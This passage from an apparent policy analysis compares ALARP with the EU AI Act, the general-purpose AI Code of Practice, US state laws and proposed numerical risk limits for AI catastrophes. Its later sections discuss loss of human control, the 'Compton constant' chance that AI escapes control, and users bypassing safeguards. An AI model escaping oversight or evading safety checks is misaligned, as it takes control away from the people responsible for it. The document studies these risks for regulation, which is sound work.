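The Act's standard is based on comparison with a human driver, whereas ALARP requires any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. Suppose careful drivers would seriously injure ten people over a certain distance and a self-driving fleet would injure eight. The fleet meets the Act's standard even if a cheap sensor would prevent four of those injuries, but ALARP would probably require the sensor. A fleet that injured twelve would fail the Act's standard even if no further improvement were practicable. One of the draft principles calls for vehicles to seek to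 minimise risk, but it contains no test of cost.

Some respondents wanted a higher standard, but the department replied that this would delay vehicles that are expected to make the roads safer. That is a reasonable argument against a higher entry requirement, but it does not justify letting manufacturers leave out a cheap improvement.

### How many miles are enough

The department also decided against a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to provide statistically significant evidence. Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a round figure for illustration. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles do better.

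| Death rate to rule out | Miles needed with no deaths | Time for 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 million miles | 30 million | 7 months |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 6 years |
| 1 per 1 billion miles | 3 billion | 60 years |

One death would raise the middle requirement to about 470 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only about a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death. If the company retrained its software during those years, its earlier miles would also be weaker evidence about the vehicles now on the road.

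Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. The research covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the data would show only that the death rate was below about 1 per 19 million miles.

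The department describes the comparison group as average drivers, not the careful and competent ones in the British standard. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. These large differences are good evidence that the vehicles were safer than the average driver where they operated, but they do not show how much safer the vehicles would be than a sober, attentive driver in Britain. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that aggregate comparisons can hide differences, since human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

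### What makes ALARP workable here

ALARP works for the weld model largely because it has one task. ONR finds a model trained to detect defects easier to validate than a general-purpose generative model. ONR expects a firm to reassess the safety case if it moves even a narrow model to a new setting. Vehicles have a wider task, but the draft principles would confine each vehicle to the conditions its maker designed it for.

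It is also clear who is responsible. A nuclear operator that buys a model from a contractor remains legally accountable for it, although the contractor may be reluctant to disclose its data. The Automated Vehicles Act makes a named "self-driving entity" responsible for each authorised vehicle. PACTS (2024), a road safety body, notes that these entities must collect and share safety data.

Firms can compare the model with a system they already have, and sometimes the old system performs better. In another of ONR's cases, the current manual method of sorting nuclear waste puts nothing in the wrong category, while the proposed model detects only about 80% of the items it should. The firm would keep a separate radiation detector to check the items the model picks out.

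Finally, people can count the failures. An inspector can re-examine a weld, and police and insurers record crashes. With enough trials, these counts give the error rates that an ALARP argument needs. The most serious failures are hard to count even in plants and vehicles, as the figure of 300 million miles shows.

A general-purpose model can enter a plant without meeting these conditions. Adelard expects off-the-shelf industrial products to contain more and more code written by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An operator who buys such a product is still responsible for its safety, but may not know which parts a model wrote or how often that model makes mistakes.

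## How much risk AI laws allow to remain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not mention ALARP, but it must still determine when a firm has done enough to reduce a risk. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that sift job applications, mark exams, score borrowers or help to run a power grid. Chatbots and similar tools have to do little more than disclose that they are AI, and most other systems face no specific requirements.

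Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the firm that develops it and puts it on the market, must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination. It must reduce those risks and keep looking for new ones throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, requires that the residual risk from each hazard and from the whole system "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify how low an acceptable risk is or who judges it. In practice the provider judges first, because it must test the system before selling it.

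### How the wording changed

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the three drafts that went into the final negotiations. The European Commission wrote the first, and the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each produced an amended version.

| Text | Wording that affects how much risk may remain |
|---|---|
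| Commission, 2021 | Providers reduce risks "as far as possible"; residual risk "judged acceptable" |
| Council, 2022 | Only the risks "most likely to occur", and only those a provider can "reasonably" mitigate |
| Parliament, 2023 | Providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible"; residual risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
| Final Act, 2024 | Providers reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible"; residual risk "judged to be acceptable" |

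The negotiators took the phrase "technically feasible" from Parliament and adopted the Council's rule that Article 9 covers only risks a provider can reasonably mitigate through design, development or technical information. They left out three of Parliament's other proposals: the word "reasonably" before "judged", a role for outside experts and stakeholders in the judgement, and a comparison of safety measures with the benefits of the system.

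The "technically feasible" standard seems to apply regardless of cost, since a measure can be feasible and still ruin the firm that adopts it. But another paragraph of Article 9 calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures, so a provider could argue that a risk is acceptable partly because reducing it further would cost too much. Legal scholars disagree about whether the final text allows this argument.

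Suppose a firm sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Adding a second model to catch the first one's mistakes would prevent harm valued at €1 million over the system's life. The table shows what three tests would require at two prices for the second model.

| Cost of the second model | Cost-benefit analysis | ALARP, disproportion factor of 10 | "As far as possible", ignoring cost |
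|---|---|---|---|
| €4 million | May refuse | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| €40 million | May refuse | May refuse | Must adopt |

Under the final Act, the firm cannot be sure, at either price, whether the second model is required. A regulator could cite "technically feasible" to demand it, while the firm could cite "acceptable" and "appropriate balance" to refuse.

### Where "as far as possible" came from

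The Commission's draft closely followed EU law on medical devices, which also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The 2017 medical device regulation defines this as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, a surgical tool that cuts with an electric current would be safer at low power, but it would no longer cut properly, so the manufacturer does not have to turn the power down. The Commission copied the phrase into its AI proposal without the definition.

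The phrase "as far as possible" had already caused a dispute over medical devices. ISO 14971, an international standard for managing their risks, had treated the phrase much like ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost as long as they gave safety much more weight. The Commission objected in 2010. The standards body ISO then worked with it on a clarification for Europe that required manufacturers to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

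According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, this made decisions less open, but cost still influenced them. The organisations that certify medical devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, manufacturers came to use "state of the art" precautions as evidence that they had reduced risks as far as possible.

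### The argument for ALARP

Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same to happen with AI, because the Commission's proposal would also have required providers to take account of the state of the art. The Commission defined the term as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found this definition so vague as to be circular, because it does not settle whether technical standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. For medical devices, the term seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry.

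If so, the largest AI companies would strongly influence how much risk the public bears. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite a report from January 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI, to keep up with OpenAI. The old level may have been too cautious, but Google was changing it for commercial reasons. HSE also starts from good practice, but it can reject a whole industry's practice as inadequate, a check that is missing when a provider simply copies the market leader.

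They preferred Parliament's approach and suggested ALARP as a "third way" if the negotiators could not agree. They thought ALARP's bias towards safety suited AI because some of its possible harms are unlikely but very grave. Risk managers also already understood the test, which lets firms consider cost openly.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino also addressed the main objection to their proposal. Deciding whether a risk to people's rights is acceptable requires a value judgement, and engineers at a company that profits from the system have neither the authority nor the neutrality to make it. Standards bodies are not an obvious alternative, because their members come mostly from industry and have little experience of human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore wanted a public regulator to give detailed guidance, with advice from the people the systems affect.

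This guidance would probably matter more than the choice of phrase. ALARP works in Britain partly because inspectors can challenge a firm's reasoning and HSE publishes what it accepts. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance, so a provider could claim that a precaution was grossly disproportionate and perhaps nobody would check it until something went wrong.

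ALARP also fits some of the Act's risks poorly. British analysts have an agreed value for preventing a death, but nobody has one for preventing an unfair rejection by recruitment software. Unlawful discrimination also remains unlawful however much it costs to prevent. Regulators could therefore use ALARP only for risks that discrimination law allows, much as HSE uses it for risks below its upper limit.

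### Reading the Act as adopted

Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the final Act already contains ALARP in substance. He matches the Act's categories to the regions of the tolerability framework: banned practices are unacceptable, high-risk systems are tolerable if their risks are ALARP, and systems with minor or no duties are broadly acceptable.

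The comparison helps explain the Act's structure, but it is a weak interpretation of the law. HSE places an activity in a region by estimating its risk, whereas the Act mostly classifies systems by their use, so a well-tested recruitment tool and a carelessly built one both count as high-risk. Article 9 also contains no gross disproportion test, and Parliament tried and failed to add a reasonableness test.

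Teichmann also treats "as far as possible" as a synonym for ALARP. The phrase still appears in Article 15, which deals with systems that keep learning after sale and may pick up errors from their own earlier outputs. In medical device law, the Commission had insisted for years that the phrase did not mean ALARP. A court could still adopt Teichmann's reading for AI, but this history gives it little support.

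Teichmann's account of the state of the art is more useful. The final Act refers to the state of the art in Article 8, which governs all the requirements for high-risk systems. Teichmann infers that the acceptable level of residual risk should fall as techniques improve. For example, some bias in a credit-scoring model may be acceptable while nobody can remove it, but once other providers can, a firm that has not done so will find it much harder to defend. HSE expects good practice to improve in the same way.

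The Act sets no numerical limit on a system's bias or errors. But it requires providers to test each system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they must choose their own numbers before they know the results. This makes a bad result harder to excuse, though a provider can still choose a lenient threshold.

### Standards and dates

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing harmonised standards for the Act at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. But the Commission asked for standards in general terms, without specifying acceptable levels of risk for particular uses. A standard for all high-risk systems could hardly set those levels, since it would have to cover both exam marking and power grids. Providers will probably still have to choose and defend their own risk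 limits.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, giving the late standards as a reason. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties but did not change the wording of the test for residual risk. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts. Once the duties apply, a provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. No authority can enforce Article 9 before those dates, so the courts have not had to decide whether a provider may refuse a feasible precaution because of its cost.

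### Whether the Act is precautionary

The bans in Article 5 are the part of the Act that people most often call precautionary. They cover, among other things, social scoring, AI that manipulates people into harming themselves, the indiscriminate collection of facial images to build databases, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Teichmann sees the bans as an application of the precautionary principle because the EU acted before these uses had spread and caused harm.

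The case for some of the bans does not depend on scientific uncertainty. Lawmakers who think social scoring violates human dignity would want to ban it even if they knew its effects exactly.

The duties for high-risk systems are precautionary in a different sense. A provider must show that its system meets the requirements before selling it, even if nobody has shown that the system has hurt anyone. The law already treats medicines and pesticides in a similar way. The requirements themselves are proportionate. The provider must take "appropriate and targeted" measures, and human oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

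Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, deny that the Act as a whole follows the precautionary principle. They accept that it has precautionary elements, namely the bans and the technical threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models. But they argue that EU digital law has moved away from the principle in three ways:

- Private firms assess the risks. For medicines, companies supply the data but a public agency decides whether to approve the product.
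- The harms are mostly to rights and democracy, which nobody can measure as a scientist measures a pollutant in the air.
- The usual response is to keep monitoring and correcting a system, while precaution in environmental law more often led to strict limits or bans.

EU digital legislation of the past decade generally does not formally invoke the precautionary principle, but the guidance does. Gulotta (2026) points out in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society* that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices cite the treaty article on precaution in environmental policy. The Commission used it to interpret "significant harm", one of the conditions for the ban on manipulative AI, and concluded that authorities should consider indirect and systemic harm as well as immediate injury.

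Gulotta wants the EU to go much further. For example, it could stop platforms that children use from offering deepfake tools, which produce realistic false images of real people, because nobody yet knows the psychological effects. She notes that the same guidelines treat bruises and temporary discomfort as too minor to count as significant harm. The Commission therefore referred to precaution but kept the ban fairly narrow. The Digital Omnibus has since added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

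Others think the Act is already too cautious. Martin Ebers, a law professor, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act rests on too little empirical evidence and lacks a risk-benefit analysis, and that this leads to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, has publicised his findings on overregulation and cost. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine about industrial firms, objects that there is "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight".

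A supporter of precaution would not accept the absence of past harm as a sufficient reason to wait, but Ebers's complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss. Under the Commission's 2000 procedure, precaution starts with a scientific assessment of the suspected harm. The AI Act instead lists whole categories of use, and duties may apply to a listed system even though nobody has assessed that type of system in detail. The Act applies before harm is proved, as those who call it precautionary say, but Vargas and De Gregorio are right that it mostly does so without the scientific step that EU law on precaution requires.

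### The acceptance test for general-purpose models

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This presumption is precautionary because it depends on the scale of training, not on any sign of harm. Developers of these models must assess and mitigate those risks.

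The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other means.

Under the safety chapter, a developer first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It then analyses each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence, and decides whether the risk is acceptable in these steps:

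1. For each risk, the developer defines tiers that it can measure. They must refer to what the model can do, and may also include estimates of the risk. The model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies why this ensures that it is.
3. It compares the model with the tiers and adds a safety margin.
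4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and assess the risks again.

For risks outside the four compulsory ones, a developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The safety margin allows for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because someone connects it to better tools. The tests may have missed some of its capabilities. And users may bypass the safeguards.

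Suppose a developer sets its next tier for cyberattacks at the point where a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 42%. If past models scored up to 10 percentage points higher after outsiders had worked with them for a few months, the new model could reach 52%. A 10-point margin would require the developer to treat the model as if it had reached the tier and apply the safeguards for it, but a 5-point margin would not. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure.

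The Code does not fix an acceptable level of risk either. An AI developer proposes and justifies the limit for its own model, whereas HSE sets the upper limit for a British factory. The Code also does not clearly require a developer to keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable, as ALARP would. Its mitigations are meant to make the risk acceptable and keep it so. A recital in the Code mentions the precautionary principle in relation to systemic risks for which the data do not yet allow a full assessment. The safety margin applies the same idea, since a developer with worse evidence needs a larger margin.

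Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How strict the acceptance test becomes will depend largely on whether the Office rejects tiers it finds too lax.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that proportionality is binding in EU law, so the Office must also match its demands to their purpose. Evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without overburdening the developer, and the article describes an opportunity for scientists to develop methods for striking that balance.

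One such method could follow the weld-inspection study by Di Francesco and colleagues, which valued further testing by whether it might change a decision. If a developer will withhold a model whatever the next test shows, the test adds little. A test just before release that could reveal a route to a biological weapon may be worth a great deal, even if it is expensive. However, the weld calculation used known error rates and repair costs, and nobody has comparable figures for biological attacks. Proportionality also limits only what the regulator can demand, and does not set how much risk a developer may leave after the tests.

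### What American states require

American lawmakers first tried to set a standard for the risk itself. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance", which sounded closer to a guarantee, but legislators softened it after the industry objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

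"Reasonable care" comes from the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list four factors that common-law courts consider: how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what the precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. A developer would therefore probably not be negligent for leaving out a precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, but ALARP would probably require that precaution.

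California's next law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not use either phrase as a condition for releasing a model. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But it sets no threshold for how likely such an incident must be before a developer has to hold a model back. Because developers write their own frameworks, one can comply by following a weak framework while another breaks the law by missing a strict target it set for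 itself.

New York made a similar change after its legislature voted. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

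Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, would require a developer to publish a safety protocol and regular risk assessments, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed the protocol. An auditor can find out whether a developer has kept its promises, which readers of a published framework usually cannot. But each developer would still write its own protocol, so an auditor could approve a developer that had promised very little.

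## Numerical risk limits for catastrophes caused by AI

European and American AI laws let developers decide how likely a catastrophe must be before a model is too dangerous to release. A risk threshold would set a limit on both probability and harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

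At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but the agreement also let them define the thresholds by what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still mostly use such capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, criticised its use of undefined terms such as "severe harm", and asked for a maximum risk stated as probability and severity.

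### What a risk threshold must specify

Regulators in other industries have used numerical risk limits for decades. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Limits for large accidents differ by up to a factor of 100,000, so a regulator who wanted to copy one for AI could choose from a wide range. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million a year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

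How strict a limit should be also depends on which dangers it covers. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. A limit for AI-assisted biological attacks should likewise be stricter than a limit for all AI catastrophes together.

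Koessler and colleagues think a one-year period might suit AI companies' planning, but a one-year limit could miss a biological weapon, which can take several years to develop. They would count harm anywhere in the world, and perhaps only direct harm, which would include harm to the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack but not to workers who lost their jobs to AI.

For dangers that existed before AI, numerical limits would usually apply to the increase that AI causes, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the size of the increase depends on the baseline. A developer that takes its rivals' models as the baseline can argue that its own model adds almost no risk. If every developer does this, the total risk can keep growing while each stays within its limit. According to *Open Problems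 in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers use different baselines, including human performance.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, because tests of what an AI model can do are more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause. Once the risk threshold is set, analysts build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and use it to find the level of capability that would push the risk over the threshold.

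In an example with invented figures, suppose a regulator decides that no AI model may add more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does £1 billion of damage. Analysts believe that 20 criminal groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Experts then estimate how much two AI models would help the groups.

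| Model available | Each group's chance of success | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 in 1,000 | 1.98% | – |
| Passes 50% of hacking tests | 1.2 in 1,000 | 2.37% | 0.39 points |
| Passes 70% of hacking tests | 1.5 in 1,000 | 2.96% | 0.98 points |

The weaker model stays within the limit and the stronger one exceeds it, so the capability threshold should be between 50% and 70%. A developer whose model exceeded that threshold would need safeguards that brought the increase back below half a point.

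Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also help the developer divide its safety budget sensibly between preventing cyberattacks and preventing biological attacks. A regulator that sets only the limit leaves companies free to find cheaper safeguards, which is useful when the technology changes quickly.

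Some critics object that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict risk thresholds to certain harms, especially those where a single event could do great damage and no company building on the model could take responsibility.

They accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, a developer that crossed one might have to tell its board or its regulator, or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax, if it had good reason to doubt the estimates or if the capability brought large benefits. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it constrains developers much less than a limit fixed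 in advance, such as HSE's upper limit, which normally applies whatever the benefits.

### Russell's yearly limit

Koessler and colleagues did not propose a number for AI, but Stuart Russell has. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave testimony in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable was closer to 1 in 100 million a year, and compared this with the background risk from asteroids.

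Russell also argues, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell would make developers prove, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a set limit. This requirement is a strong form of precaution. Russell wants governments to set such limits for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*.

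The nuclear comparison is less reliable than it seems. Koch gives the accepted chance of a meltdown as 1 in a million a year, ten times Russell's figure in the interview. The United States requires the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, although such damage need not release much radiation. Russell also does not show how he derived his limit for extinction. It is 10 to 100 times lower than his limit for a meltdown, but extinction would kill vastly more people than any reactor accident. One weakness of the asteroid comparison is that nobody chose the risk from asteroids, and an equal risk from AI would double the total.

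These objections matter less if the actual risk is close to what some AI researchers believe. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year. In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million" (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). He seems to have compared a total probability with a yearly limit, which exaggerates the gap, though it is still enormous when both figures are yearly.

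### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark and his students at MIT want to measure the risk before anyone debates a limit. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Tegmark, a co-author, told reporters that companies building superintelligence should have to calculate this probability, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

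Engels and colleagues also consider a danger that recurs with each new generation of AI. As with other repeated risks of ruin, the chance of keeping control throughout shrinks with each generation. If a new generation arrives every six months and each has a 1% chance of escape, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about 34 years. If each has a 10% chance, it falls to one half after a little over three years. A regulator would therefore have to limit both the size of the risk and how often developers take it.

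The name refers to Arthur Compton, a scientific leader of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. In the usual story, Compton agreed to go ahead only if the chance was below a fixed limit, and the physicists calculated that it was.

Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give the limit as 3 in 100,000, but other accounts give lower figures. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives 3 in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives slightly less than 1 in 3 million, though it relies on the same source as the Nautilus article, a 1959 magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck. The historian James Hershberg gives 3 in 10 million in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous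 Uncertainties*. The highest of these figures is 100 times the lowest.

There may never have been a limit. Many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is doubtful how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that igniting the air was "simply impossible". He and others had found that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it at any temperature the bomb could reach. Bethe insisted that this was clear before the first test in July 1945. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said instead that physicists made the decisive calculations only after the test.

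If Bethe is right, the physicists used a well-tested theory to rule the disaster out, rather than accepting a small risk of it. No comparable theory exists for advanced AI, so a Compton constant calculated for AI would depend much more on judgement than the physicists' calculation did.

### Why expert estimates differ so much

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reported. Other well-known estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty:

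| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Negligible | Losing control of AI |
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | 10% | Catastrophic harm to humanity |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Elon Musk, in 2024 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Catastrophic harm to humanity |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | 90% | A threat to humanity from highly advanced AI |

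These are the opinions of prominent people, several of whom run or work for AI companies, not survey results. Some other figures are second-hand. For example, Russell says engineers at leading companies have privately told him 60% or 70%.

Estimates vary partly because researchers are answering different questions. Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it would escape control if it arrived, and a 25% chance that everyone would die if it escaped. One could report a 40% chance of losing control if superintelligence arrives, and the other a 5% chance of extinction within ten years. Their figures would differ by a factor of eight even though they agree on all three probabilities.

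Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, also treats risk as the product of a hazard, exposure to it and vulnerability to it. He argues that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and that nobody has explained which outcomes count as similarly bad to extinction. Russell's argument also confuses extinction with other catastrophes. He told his New Delhi audience that developers put a 25% probability on killing every person on Earth, but Amodei's 25% figure was reportedly for catastrophic harm, which need not kill everyone.

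Estimates would still differ even if everyone agreed on definitions, because they also depend on judgements about how soon much more capable systems will arrive, whether researchers will learn to control them and how governments will respond. Russell testified that it is very difficult to give a reliable percentage, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. Nobody can correct an estimate of extinction by checking it against past outcomes, as a weather forecaster can with the chance of rain.

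### Extending the British line to extinction

HSE's limit line for accidents at a single industrial site passes through 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. Its formula is F = 0.01/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Extended to eight billion deaths, the line gives a limit of 1.25 in a trillion a year, or once in 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

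The table compares this with other possible limits. The last column multiplies each probability by eight billion.

| Source of the limit | Yearly chance of extinction | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level for one person | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Russell's higher figure | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
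| Russell's lower figure | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| British line for societal risk, slope −1 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

HSE's limits for individuals are unsuitable for extinction risk. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would therefore satisfy the limit for a member of the public, although humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Russell's limits are much stricter, but still 800 to 8,000 times laxer than the extended line.

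The extended line would be a poor regulatory limit. It extends a judgement about one industrial site to an event that kills 160 million times as many people. The result also depends heavily on the slope. A line through the same British point with a slope of −2 would allow extinction only once in about 128 billion billion years. Nobody could show that an AI model met either limit, so a regulator who enforced one would in effect ban frontier AI. It is also unclear whether the AI equivalent of a site is a model, a company or the whole industry.

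If a regulator treats extinction as an ordinary accident on a larger scale, the arithmetic rules out accepting a yearly risk of 1%, or even 1 in a million. Accepting such a risk requires another justification, such as very large benefits.

### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

Cost-benefit analysis produces a more plausible spending figure. Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives a year on average. If preventing each death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £16 billion a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, developers might have to adopt the measure unless it cost more than £160 billion a year.

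In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes a similar calculation. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, he writes, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. At £2 million per life, that is worth more than £16 trillion.

Both results depend on the size of the reduction, which nobody can measure. If the safety measure cut the yearly risk by one in a billion, its benefit would be £16 million instead of £16 billion. A developer and its critics could easily disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how much an extra month of testing would reduce the risk, and therefore about whether it was worthwhile.

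The monetary value placed on a life is also unreliable at this scale. The £2 million figure is based on what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk when the rest of society is unaffected. Removing a 1% yearly chance of extinction would save 80 million lives a year on average. At £2 million each, those lives would be worth £160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. People cannot pay more than they have, so this total shows only that the risk is intolerable.

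### Why AI strains these methods

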